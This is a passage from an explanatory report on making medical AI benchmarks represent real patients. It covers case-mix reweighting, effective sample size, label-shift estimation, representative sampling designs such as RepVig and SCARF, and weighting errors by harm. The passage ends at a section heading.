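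Records also contain test results only for patients whom doctors chose to test. If doctors test mainly patients who look ill, the share of positive results will be higher among tested patients than it would be among all patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with this problem in estimating how a model trained at one hospital would perform at three others. Its outcomes include raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, which is unknown for patients who never had the blood test.

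Errors in the target shares have a limited effect on the score. For example, if a disease's share is set 5 percentage points too high, and the model is 20 points less accurate on that disease than on others, the weighted score is only 1 point too low. Disease shares change with the seasons, public health measures and the age of the population, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out, so even accurate figures go out of date.

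One sensible approach is to report scores for several target mixes. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) does this for models that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It gives the X-rays with tuberculosis a total weight of 10%, 20% or 50% on its original datasets, and 5%, 10% or 20% on an additional dataset. Readers can then use the score for the mix closest to that of their own clinic.

### The cost in precision

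A weighted set gives a less precise score than an unweighted set of the same size. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

In the example with 1,000 questions, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,495, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,495, or about 670. Reweighting makes the benchmark about as precise as one with a third fewer questions, because the 450 rare ones now carry only a tenth of the weight. This formula assumes that accuracy is about equally variable in every category. A more exact calculation uses the accuracies themselves, with nᵢ for the number of questions in category i:

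standard error = √(Σ cᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ nᵢ)

For Model A, the 95% margin of error, which is about twice the standard error, grows from 2.7 to 3.5 points.

Matching more characteristics usually reduces the effective sample size further. In a simulation, *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (2026) reweighted a clinical trial's patients to resemble another population in five characteristics and in the share of patients with a certain biomarker (35% in the trial and 70% in the target). The effective sample size fell to 49.3% of the original.

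### Diseases with few or no questions

Precision can fall much further when the categories are single diseases. Suppose a disease accounts for 10% of visits but only three of the 1,000 questions. Each of those questions gets a weight of 33, so one answer moves the whole score by 3.3 points. If the model's true accuracy on the disease is 50%, the three questions alone add a standard error of 0.10 × √(0.25 ÷ 3), or about 2.9 points. Even if the other questions keep nearly equal weights, the effective sample size drops to about 240.

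The standard error can also be misleadingly small. If the model gets all three questions right, the formula gives zero uncertainty for that disease, even though a model that is right half the time would do so one time in eight. MedQA's English test set is small enough that this is a practical problem.

Reweighting cannot correct for a disease that has no questions in the benchmark. The method of Lipton and colleagues requires every disease in the target population to also occur in the source data. A benchmark maker can at least report how much of the target population the questions cover. If they cover diseases that account for 92% of visits, and the model's weighted accuracy on those visits is 75%, its accuracy on all visits must be between 69% and 77%, depending on whether it gets none or all of the remaining 8% right.

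The simplest remedy is to use broader categories. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a tool that estimates a model's performance on new, unlabelled data. Its rule of thumb is to treat a class separately only if it has tens of labelled cases, and to group classes when some are rare. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) took a similar approach with a Chinese exam benchmark, comparing models only on those of 36 clinical departments that had more than 50 questions.

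Reweighting by broad categories does not correct the mix within each category. If osteoarthritis and rheumatoid arthritis are both classed as "joint disease", that category gets the right total weight, but most of that weight may still go to rheumatoid arthritis questions.

Another remedy is to set a maximum weight, which is called trimming. Capping the weight of the three questions at 10 instead of 33 raises the effective sample size from about 240 to about 780. But the disease then counts for only 3.2% of the score instead of 10%. If the model is 20 points less accurate on it than on the rest, the score is about 1.4 points too high. Trimming therefore replaces some random error with a bias towards the original benchmark, and a report of the score should state the cap.

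A hierarchical model avoids both coarse categories and arbitrary caps by using results from similar diseases. It estimates a language model's accuracy on each disease as a weighted average of its score on that disease and its average score on related ones. The fewer questions the disease has, the closer the estimate is to the average for related diseases. Suppose a language model gets one of three osteoarthritis questions right and averages 75% on joint diseases, and its true accuracy typically varies by about 10 points from one joint disease to another. The estimate for osteoarthritis is then about 69%. If it had got 33 of 100 osteoarthritis questions right, the estimate would be about 40%, because 100 questions are much stronger evidence than three.

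With three questions on osteoarthritis, a hierarchical model cuts the disease's contribution to the standard error from nearly 3 points to about 1. This gain depends on the diseases being similar enough. If the language model is poor at osteoarthritis, three questions will not be enough to show it. A hierarchical model can also estimate performance on a disease with no questions, but that estimate is entirely a guess from the related diseases.

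### A Bayesian estimate of clinical performance

The most ambitious attempt to derive a representative score from published test results, Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (2025), uses a hierarchical model but does not correct for case mix. Kim and Yoon collected 702 scores of 85 language models from 168 studies that they describe as evaluations in real-world clinical settings. Each study compared at least three models. They then checked whether models that rank high on a benchmark also rank high on these clinical tasks.

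Of the nine medical and six general benchmarks tested, MedQA was the best predictor of clinical performance. Its average rank correlation with the clinical results was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Its average correlation with other medical benchmarks was 0.81. The table shows how the clinical correlation varies by type of task.

| Clinical tasks | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA |
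|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 |
| Orthopaedics and procedures | 9 | 0.87 |
| General internal medicine | 22 | 0.38 |
| Board exam questions | 19 | 0.76 |
| Clinical vignettes | 34 | 0.54 |

Kim and Yoon conclude that MedQA reflects skill in treatment, diagnosis and clinical knowledge, but not in communication, long-term care or extracting information. They inferred this from the correlations, without sorting MedQA's questions by skill.

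They then estimated each model's "representative" clinical performance with this equation:

score = model's ability + effect of task type + effect of data source + effect of evaluation method + noise

The aim is to keep a model from ranking low just because researchers gave it hard tasks. Of the 59 models, versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o ranked highest, and several ranked above the average doctor. Kim and Yoon say that these models match or exceed physicians in real-world clinical settings.

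That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Two-thirds of the 702 scores come from multiple-choice tests. Board exams supplied 16% of the scores, quizzes 23% and vignettes 39%, but the vignettes include cases based on real patients, published case reports and patients invented by language models. The doctors' average has the same weakness, so the result mostly compares models and doctors on written tests. The reliance on exams also makes the overall correlation of 0.59 hard to interpret, since it partly reflects how one exam correlates with others.

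Kim and Yoon left medical specialty out of the equation because studies categorise it inconsistently and its effect was unclear. The estimates therefore reflect the mix of specialties researchers chose to study, in which ophthalmology accounts for 8.5% of scores.

Adding one more term would not fix this, because every term apart from ability raises or lowers all models equally. None of them can represent one model being better on rare diseases and another on common ones. A reweighted estimate would need a separate ability for each model in each area, averaged using each area's share of the target population. The data are probably too sparse for that, because the average task compares only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

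Some of the resulting ranks are hard to believe. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ranks far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kim and Yoon warn that the Llama estimate is uncertain because few studies link that model to others. The low correlation for general internal medicine is more informative because that area is closest to ordinary practice and has the most tasks in the analysis. It suggests that MedQA only weakly predicts how models would rank there.

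### Estimating shares from unlabelled cases

A clinic may have thousands of patient records but no reliable list of diagnoses. If a model's error rates are known, its answers on those records can reveal how common each disease is. Suppose that a model detects a disease in 80% of people who have it and wrongly reports it in 20% of those who don't. If it reports the disease in 26% of a clinic's patients, the true share is:

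(26% − 20%) ÷ (80% − 20%) = 10%

With many diseases, the error rates form a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true disease. The calculation becomes a set of equations, one per answer, which Lipton and colleagues solve directly for the weights. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but it has to distinguish the diseases, because the equations cannot separate two diseases for which it gives the same mix of answers.

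Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. Their method starts by assuming that the new cases have the same disease shares as the training data, then repeats two steps:

- For each case, multiply the probability of each disease by its currently estimated share divided by its training share, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.
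- Average these probabilities over all cases to get a new estimate of the shares.

If the model in the example had trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the estimated share would fall from 50% to 36%, then 27%, then 22%, and eventually settle at 10%. Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets in which the true share was 20%, using models trained on equal numbers.

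| Dataset | Repeated adjustment | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% |

Both methods assume label shift, and both can fail when patients differ in other ways. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, tried them on patients from five Asian countries. Between 16% and 61% of the patients in each dataset had dengue, a mosquito-borne infection. The median estimate was about 28% above the true share with the confusion matrix and 20% above it with repeated adjustment. Several confusion-matrix estimates were even below 0% or above 100%. (In the example above, this would happen if the model reported the disease in fewer than 20% of patients.)

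Averaging the model's uncorrected probabilities gave a median error of only about 2%, but none of the three methods was reliable across datasets. The studies had admitted patients by different criteria, so the typical dengue patient probably differed from study to study. When Lu and colleagues used the true share to correct the model's probabilities, the fit improved in 20 of 28 pairs of datasets.

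Accurate disease shares can be enough to improve estimates substantially. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026) tests a model that estimates the risk of heart abnormalities from an electrocardiogram. Correcting the model's output with the prevalences in its training data, without any local diagnoses, cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 25 percentage points to 1.4. Recalibration with local diagnoses worked better where local prevalence differed most from that in the training data.

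A recent study of deaths in Mozambique used the confusion-matrix approach on a national scale. In much of the country, nobody examines the body, so computer programs assign a cause of death from interviews with relatives. *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) measured the programs' error rates on 1,379 newborn deaths for which expert panels had determined the cause from tissue samples, laboratory tests and other records. The programs recognised 12% to 22% of the deaths from infection, and often attributed the others to premature birth.

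Correcting for these errors in 1,192 other newborn deaths raised infection's estimated share from 26% to 58%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 68%. Premature birth's share fell from 29% to 12%. Target shares from automatically coded records can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

Pramanik and colleagues had data on few deaths from some countries, so they used a hierarchical model that moves a country's error rates towards the average of all countries when that country has little data. They acknowledge that they cannot check whether the error rates from the surveillance sites apply to the rest of Mozambique.

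Changes in disease shares may also differ between groups of patients. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses hospital data to simulate changes that differ between men and women. In one test with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a classifier's balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) was 51% without correction, 58% with standard label-shift methods, and 70% with a method that allowed for the difference between the sexes. Where the data permit, benchmark makers should therefore consider weighting by age and sex as well as by disease.

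The main difficulty in reweighting a medical benchmark is getting the error rates. A model's errors on exam questions don't reliably predict its errors on real records, because the classic presentations in exam questions are easier to recognise. Measuring its errors on real records requires a sample of routine cases with confirmed diagnoses, and anyone with such a sample could also test the model on it directly.

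### What weights cannot correct

Reweighting corrects how much each disease counts but not how typical its cases are. In the earlier calculation for o3, reweighting RadM-Bench's teaching cases to match the hospital's share of rare diseases removed only part of the gap between o3's scores on teaching and routine cases. If every heart failure patient in a benchmark has all the textbook signs, reweighting can't add patients who lack some of them.

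Reweighting can still leave a large error, as the simulated clinical trials mentioned above show. Its estimates were right on average when patients in the trial and the target population received the same kind of treatment after their disease progressed. When later treatment differed, the estimates were off by five to six times their usual random variation, even though the weighted patients matched the target population on every measured characteristic.

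Benchmark makers could also label cases as typical or atypical and weight those groups, but they would need to know what share of a clinic's heart failure patients are typical, which diagnosis codes do not record. Clinical notes may offer a partial substitute. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used clinical context to make patients with and without a given finding more comparable, first by reweighting and then by matching similar patients. An image model's score for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.88 to 0.86 with reweighting and to 0.72 with matching, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Scores for the other 12 labels also fell with reweighting and fell further with matching, so reweighting may remove only a small part of the difference between patient groups.

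Reweighting also treats the model's answers as fixed, although a good model should answer differently in a clinic where rare diseases are less common than in the benchmark. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image tasks, recommends estimating prevalence where the model will be used and adjusting the model's probabilities to match before calculating the score. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to describe the target setting in the prompt and rerun the benchmark before applying the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the radiology quiz changed when the prompt mentioned primary care, so weighting its original answers would not show how it would respond to a general practitioner who described the setting.

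## How can a new test set be drawn to match real patients?

If the makers of a new test set draw its cases from the target population by a fixed rule, its case mix will match that population from the start, apart from chance variation. Suppose a group of clinics sees 200,000 patients a year, 100 of whom have a particular rare disease (1 in 2,000), and researchers want a test set of 1,000 patients. The table compares four ways of drawing it.

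| Design | How researchers pick patients | Expected cases of the rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive sampling | Every eligible patient from a start date until the set is full | 0.5 |
| Simple random sampling | Any of the year's patients, all with an equal chance | 0.5 |
| Quotas | A fixed number for each symptom or age group | About 0.5, unless the disease has its own quota |
| Stratified sampling with over-drawing | At random, 30 of the 100 with the disease and 970 of the rest | 30 |

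Consecutive sampling stops anyone from picking the instructive cases. But these clinics would fill the set in under two days, and those days might fall during a flu epidemic. Simple random sampling from the whole year avoids this. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* used both consecutive and random sampling for chest X-rays. It took the first 1,000 eligible X-rays in each of three parts of Glasgow's health service, then drew another 1,000 at random from a year's records, keeping each age group's share.

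Quotas guarantee the right proportions only for the characteristics they cover. If staff fill the chest pain quota with the clearest records, the set will have the right amount of chest pain but too few vague cases of it. Choosing the records for each quota at random prevents this.

### Why rare diseases need over-drawing

Consecutive sampling needs about 60,000 patients to collect 30 cases of a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 patients, and there is still almost a 50% chance of getting fewer than 30. Being 95% sure of reaching 30 takes about 79,000 patients. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing no cases at all. Even 30 cases give an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 70% of them right, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

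Over-drawing the rare disease puts the 30 cases into a test set of 1,000, and weights then restore the true mix. In the example, each patient with the rare disease represents 3.3 patients (100 ÷ 30) and each of the others represents 206 (199,900 ÷ 970). Weighting reduces the effective sample size for the overall score by only about 3%, to about 970. Reweighting the benchmark with 45% rare cases in the previous section reduced it by a third.

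The weights come from how the cases are drawn, so researchers don't need published prevalence figures, which often don't exist. Of the 780 rare diseases in the cases that Jiang and colleagues used, only 372 had a documented prevalence class. Treating the undocumented diseases as "less rare" would have lowered the language models' accuracy on the "less rare" group from about 40% to about 19%.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows that simple random, stratified and evenly balanced draws all give the right answer on average once weighted, so the choice between them depends on precision. Simple random sampling is less precise than stratified sampling in the same proportions, because the number of rare cases also varies from draw to draw.

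Over-drawing can make estimates much more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated checking a language model that looks for uncommon topics in notes of meetings with businesses. The simulation drew 60 items from each of ten bands of predicted probability and weighted the results. This cut the variance of the estimated recall (the share of relevant items found) to just over a third of what random sampling gave.

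Researchers must know roughly who has the rare disease before they draw the test set. Diagnosis codes can serve as a first guess, but they miss patients. Suppose the code misses half of the 100 patients in the example. Researchers draw 30 of the 50 who have the code, so each represents about 1.7 patients. The other 50 are among the remaining 199,950 people, and a draw of 970 from that group will usually miss them all. If it includes one, that patient represents 206 people and carries 80% of the weight in the model's score on the disease. Also searching doctors' notes, as Eiz AlDin and colleagues did in Boston, would reduce this problem.

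Error-prone records can still help in choosing which patients to sample. *Improving optimal subsampling through stratification* (2025) compared sampling designs on records from an HIV clinic, where 6% of patients developed an AIDS-defining illness within ten years but an error-prone version of the records flagged 13%. Among the designs that relied on the error-prone version, stratified sampling was the most efficient when a pilot study of 100 or 125 patients guided it. With a pilot of 75, it was less efficient than sampling flagged and unflagged patients separately.

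Reviewers tend to distrust test sets with extra cases of disease. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, rated two at high risk of bias because their enriched or convenience samples excluded a sizeable share of routine screens. Including extra cases doesn't cause this problem as long as every routine patient keeps a known chance of selection.

### RepVig

The choice of cases can matter a lot when testing symptom checkers, the apps and websites that advise users whether and how urgently to seek care. Since 2015, many researchers have tested them on the same 45 vignettes, which clinicians wrote using textbooks and other medical sources. Fifteen are emergencies, 15 call for an ordinary doctor's appointment, and 15 need only self-care. One vignette includes a doctor's findings from examining a swollen eyelid, which a user at home would not have.

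*The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) drew 45 new cases from people who were deciding whether to seek care. This approach follows the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that experimenters should sample test situations from the environment to which they want to generalise, which he called representative design. The usual alternative, systematic design, varies chosen features and so separates features that occur together in real life. For example, chest pain with shortness of breath most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old but a panic attack in a 20-year-old, so changing only the age in a vignette may also change the right answer. However, representative design makes it harder to tell which feature caused a difference in results.

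Kopka and colleagues collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer questions. Removing duplicates and posts of over 1,000 characters left 5,388. They then drew posts at random and assigned each suitable one to a quota for its symptom. The quotas came from a study of what people enter into a symptom checker, and included five cases of musculoskeletal pain, five gynaecological problems and four lumps or tumours, but only one headache and one upper respiratory complaint. The target population was app users, so the mix differs greatly from that of the Beijing clinics, where coughs were the most common complaint.

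Kopka and colleagues went through 526 posts to fill the quotas. They included 45, passed over 58 whose quota was already full, and rejected 423 as unsuitable. Many of the reasons for rejection fit the purpose, such as the patient having already seen a doctor about the symptoms. But they also rejected posts with too little detail, and real users presumably often enter descriptions like these into apps. They corrected typing errors and standardised units in the accepted posts but changed nothing else. Two physicians independently judged how urgent each case was and settled disagreements by discussion.

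Two students entered the new cases into 12 apps, and 198 people without professional medical training judged 20 cases each. The five language models (GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2) are long out of date, so the results matter mainly as evidence about the test sets. The table shows the percentage of cases each group judged correctly.

| Group and case set | All cases | Emergencies | Ordinary appointments | Self-care |
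|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, traditional | 48.9 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 31.7 |
| Apps, representative | 67.8 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 46.8 |
| Language models, traditional | 57.8 | 66.7 | 88.0 | 18.7 |
| Language models, representative | 67.6 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 6.2 |
| Laypeople, traditional | 60.9 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 46.7 |
| Laypeople, representative | 62.4 | 78.6 | 73.2 | 34.6 |

The language models scored about 10 points higher overall on the representative cases than on the traditional ones, even though their accuracy on self-care cases was two-thirds lower. The mix of urgency levels explains this. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) reports that the representative set has 2 emergencies, 30 cases for an ordinary appointment and 13 for self-care. Reweighting the traditional cases to that mix would raise the language models' score on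 them from 57.8% to 67.0%, almost exactly their score on the representative cases.

The same reweighting would raise the apps' score only from 48.9% to 52.0%, so most of their 19-point gain has other causes. The new cases may have been easier for them. The scoring may also have helped, because an app got credit if either of the two students obtained the right advice. The apps' results on the traditional cases date from 2020, so the apps may have improved since. The comparison is more reliable for the language models, because Kopka and colleagues tested them on both sets within two days.

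The language models' 67.6% is also barely above the 67% that a program would score on the representative set by recommending an ordinary appointment every time, since 30 of the 45 cases call for one. The same program would score 33% on the traditional set. Anyone who uses a representative set should therefore report accuracy at each urgency level and compare the overall score with that of a program that always gives the same answer.

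The rankings changed too. Kopka and colleagues ranked the apps with a score that gives harder cases more weight. Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh, while Everyday Health and Symptomate rose from joint last to joint third. Among the language models, GPT-4 stayed first and Llama 2 rose from last to second. That change means little, because the models' accuracies on the representative cases typically differed from their average by about 2.5 points, only slightly more than the 2.2 points that one case is worth.

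With 45 cases, a score near 67% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and only two of the cases are emergencies. Two cases are too few to support Kopka and colleagues' conclusion that laypeople are better at spotting emergencies than earlier research suggested. People who post on a Reddit forum may also differ from other app users. They were willing to describe their symptoms in public, for instance, and to wait for a volunteer to reply.

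The physicians' judgements are another weak point. Kopka, He and Feufel ran the 45 cases ten times each on 22 ChatGPT models. The best, o1-mini, agreed with the physicians 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning disagreed with them in 217 of 450 runs, and in 216 of those it recommended more urgent care. No model agreed with the physicians in any run on 3 of the 13 self-care cases. The models may well be too cautious, but two physicians can also be wrong. If those three patients should have seen a doctor, a model that said so would have a score about 7 percentage points too low.

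### SCARF and the cases it drops

In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026), Kopka and Feufel turn this work into a checklist called SCARF, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework. Evaluators first define the decision and population to study, then draw real cases with the right mix of symptoms and urgency levels. Two panels of physicians rate the cases separately and discuss any disagreements. After a pilot test and removing some cases, at least two people enter every remaining case into every app, answering "not sure" when the case lacks the information an app asks for. The evaluators report accuracy at each urgency level, how safe the advice is, and how often errors are overcautious. The best tools are then tested with users and finally in clinical trials.

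The minimum in SCARF is 45 cases. Kopka and Feufel say the number should ideally come from a power analysis, but they recommend this minimum because one evaluator can manage it and several studies have used it.

The pruning step conflicts with the aim of representing real patients. Evaluators calculate each case's item-total correlation, which measures whether the apps that get the case right also tend to do well on the other cases, and drop the case if the correlation is zero or negative. They may also drop cases that no app solves. To avoid inflating the scores, they can keep such cases if they are clinically plausible and physicians can solve them.

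Exam writers use the same statistic to find faulty questions, and a negative value can mean that the official answer is wrong. But it can also mean that the patient is unusual in a way that misleads the better apps. If 10% of real users are like that, a test set without them no longer represents users, and the better apps' scores will be too high. The statistic is also very noisy with few apps. With 13 apps, a case with a true correlation of 0.2 would show a negative one about a quarter of the time.

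*Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (2024) applied the rule to RepVig's cases. Six cases had negative correlations for the apps. Dropping them unbalanced the symptom quotas, so the researchers shrank the set by 40%, cutting every quota by about the same share. They merged three symptom groups that had only one case each and kept two of the three cases. At that rate, an evaluator would have to start with about 75 cases to finish with SCARF's minimum of 45.

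Scores on the reduced set correlated strongly with scores on the full set (0.75 to 0.997, depending on the measure). This is weaker support than it seems, because the reduced set is part of the full one. A high correlation also shows that the apps keep roughly the same order, but their scores could still be higher or lower on the reduced set.

The rule failed for language models. All five models failed the same nine cases, seven more cases had negative correlations, and only six had positive ones. The researchers kept the full set for language models and recommended separate reduced sets for apps and laypeople, which would make the three groups harder to compare. A better rule would have physicians re-examine every case with a negative correlation and drop it only if they find a fault.

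### Condensing 50,000 patients into 514 cases

*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) combines random sampling with explicit weights on a much larger scale. It starts with 3.2 million assessments from Germany's medical on-call service and the reception desks it shares with hospital emergency departments. The assessments cover a full year to allow for seasonal effects. A simple random sample small enough for doctors to review would have contained many near-identical common complaints and few or no examples of some rare emergencies.

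Seidel and colleagues therefore drew 50,000 assessments at random and used a program to group those with similar answers. They kept the 498 groups with at least 30 patients, plus 16 smaller ones that consisted entirely of emergencies. These 514 groups cover 96.8% of the sample. Each group is represented by one written case, weighted by the number of patients in the group. If a triage tool misjudges a case with a weight of 200, it would misjudge an estimated 200 patients in the sample.

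The weighted cases match the sample well on most kinds of symptom but less well on other characteristics. The share of women rises from 57.4% in the sample to 70.9% in the weighted cases, and the share in the least urgent category falls from 14.0% to 7.7%. This happens because each case represents a whole group, so a group that is 60% female will tend to get a female patient. The sex imbalance may have little effect on urgency advice. When Seidel and colleagues switched the patient's sex in cases where it shouldn't matter, their triage system changed its advice in only three of them.

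The bigger problem for a benchmark is that the cases are too typical. Seidel and colleagues designed each case to be near the centre of its group and to answer as many of the triage questions as possible. 75.5% of the cases are composites that match no single patient. Even if the weights were perfect, a model could score higher on these cases than on the patients they represent. Drawing one real patient at random from each group would avoid this. The weighted score would be noisier, but it would be right on average for the patients in the 514 groups.

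### Planning and reporting the mix

Makers of teaching cases can also plan a collection's mix before writing anything. Mayer, Da Silva Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Planning a Collection of Virtual Patients to Train Clinical Reasoning*, describe a blueprint for 200 simulated patients by six institutions in five European countries. They worked in four steps:

1. Choose the characteristics to specify for every patient, such as the main symptom, diagnosis, age, occupation, disability and place of treatment.
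2. Find statistics for comparison.
3. Enter 75 existing patients and have each of the five partners propose 25 more.
4. Compare the result with the statistics and revise it until everyone agrees.

The third step shows why a plan is useful. The partners' first choices of diagnosis differed substantially from published lists of common conditions, and they needed structured rounds of discussion to settle the final list. Even the finished blueprint has too many teachers and health professionals, occupations the planners knew well.

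Mayer and colleagues describe the blueprint as representative of the European population, which is fair for age, sex, smoking and disability. Among the patients aged 15 or over, 17% smoke, while 18% of people in the EU smoke daily. But the blueprint does not represent how often doctors see each disease. Of its 176 diagnoses, 154 appear only once, so most common and uncommon diseases count equally. Only 19% of the patients have symptoms with a chronic onset, and only 34% of the consultations take place in a medical practice. This variety is useful for teaching, but a benchmark built from the blueprint would need to weight its cases to match real patients.

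Existing benchmarks could at least report what they contain. Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple propose that every health benchmark publish a "query profile" with five parts: the medical topics, the purposes of the questions, how much context they give, how complex and risky they are, and whether they include data such as laboratory results. The proposal is modeled on CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials, which requires researchers to report who took part so that readers can judge to whom the results apply. It doesn't require them to prove that a treatment works differently in the people they left out.

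A free program from the same team produces the profile automatically, but its labels need checking. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 90% of labels overall but differed significantly in how they distributed questions among specialties and care settings, which are important parts of the case mix. An earlier set of keyword rules labelled all 1,750 fitness questions as obesity questions, and the researchers discarded those labels.

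The profile also uses its own topic categories, because official disease classifications are built around confirmed diagnoses, which people asking questions often lack. This makes the profile hard to compare with visit surveys. A clinic also can't work out from the profile alone how a model would do on its patients. For that, it needs the model's published score in each category, so that it can apply its own weights.

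### Privacy, uncertain diagnoses and single hospitals

Routine cases come from medical records, which researchers can rarely share freely. Seidel and colleagues could use the German data because the law allows its processing for quality assurance, and only authorised staff had access. They plan to publish their cases once doctors have reviewed them. Composite cases should be easier to release than real records, but they lose atypical patients. Forum posts are already public, so a language model may have been trained on them. Kopka and colleagues therefore recommend drawing new cases regularly instead of using one fixed set. A written sampling rule makes this practical because each new draw represents the same kind of patient.

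Mild illness often has no confirmed diagnosis. If benchmark makers drop every patient without one, they leave out common mild conditions, as happens in the Massachusetts case series. They can avoid this by scoring the urgency of the advice instead of the diagnosis, as RepVig does, or by accepting several reasonable diagnoses. They could also follow patients for some weeks to see whether a serious disease appears.

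Follow-up is often incomplete even for serious diseases. In the *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* review, seven of the 13 studies checked women with negative screens against a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening. In such a study, a cancer that the test misses can be counted as a correct negative result.

Many test sets also come from a single hospital. *Slice-Level Deep Learning Classification of Acute Cholecystitis on Contrast-Enhanced CT* covers 80 patients from one centre, 51 of whom had an inflamed gallbladder. A program that called every scan positive would be right 64% of the time. The patients with the disease were also on average 18 years older than the others, so a model could do fairly well by recognising signs of age.

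More patients from the same hospital would not show how a model does elsewhere. Suppose the model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its score at one hospital is then uncertain by about 10 points as an estimate of its average accuracy across hospitals, no matter how many patients are tested there. Testing many patients at each of ten randomly chosen hospitals reduces the uncertainty to about 3 points.

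## Should a benchmark match prevalence at all?

Whether a benchmark should match prevalence depends on how people will use the score. Readers may take an accuracy of 85% to mean that the model will be right about 85 of a clinic's next 100 patients. The score can support that reading only if it is based on the clinic's case mix and on cases as hard as the clinic's own. If the benchmark's mix is arbitrary, 85% doesn't estimate the model's accuracy for any group of patients.

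People use benchmark scores as forecasts. Raman and colleagues say the purpose of comparing models on benchmarks is to guide decisions about deployment. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* warns that rankings can serve as marketing claims or justify using a model in settings the benchmark does not reflect.

The main argument against matching is that some errors matter far more than others. Mistaking a cold for hay fever does almost no harm, but mistaking a heart attack for indigestion may kill the patient. A matched set counts each as one error and contains far more colds than heart attacks. Rajkomar and colleagues classified 72.7% of the public's questions in their six benchmarks as low-risk. They argue that a 90% score on mostly low-risk questions gives no assurance about how a model would respond to a suicidal teenager.

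A matched set also contains too few dangerous cases to test how well a model recognises them. If it has only ten, a model that recognised them all could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%. This is a good reason not to simply copy the clinic's mix, but a benchmark can still report a matched score by including extra dangerous cases and weighting them down to their share in the clinic.

Finally, a tool may be meant for patients whom ordinary doctors find hard to diagnose or treat. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They describe the cases as "low acuity but perplexing" and say the results may not apply to straightforward primary care visits. A benchmark for such a tool should still match the mix of questions doctors send to specialists, but NOHARM includes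 ten cases from each of ten specialties regardless of how often doctors consult them.

### Weighting errors by harm

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic, 980 with minor illnesses and 20 with dangerous ones. The table compares two hypothetical models, first by number of errors and then by errors weighted for harm. An error on a minor illness counts as 1 and an error on a dangerous one as 24, the weights NOHARM gives to mild and severe harm.

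| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 980 minor illnesses | 49 | 98 |
| Errors on 20 dangerous illnesses | 10 | 2 |
| Total errors | 59 | 100 |
| Total harm | 49 + 10 × 24 = 289 | 98 + 2 × 24 = 146 |

Model C is more accurate than Model D (94.1% against 90%), but its errors do about twice as much harm. The two models do equal harm when an error on a dangerous illness is about six times as bad as one on a minor illness (49 ÷ 8). Model D is the better choice for anyone who thinks the ratio is higher.

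The harm of an error also depends on which wrong diagnosis the model gives. Suppose Model D's errors on minor illnesses are false alarms that send people to hospital, each weighted 3, while Model C only confuses one minor illness with another. Model D's total then rises to 342, and Model C is again the better choice. Weights should therefore apply to particular errors, not just diseases. Wu and colleagues do this by having doctors rate each action a model might recommend or omit. They found severe errors in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

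A benchmark that doesn't match prevalence also weights cases implicitly. If half of its cases were dangerous, each kind of dangerous case would count 49 times as much, relative to a minor one, as it does in the clinic above. MedR-Bench, with 45% rare-disease cases, gives rare diseases about 16 times as much weight, relative to common ones, as a set with 5% would. Nobody chose that weight to reflect harm, and rarity is a poor guide to danger, since heart attacks and strokes are common.

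### Who should choose the weights

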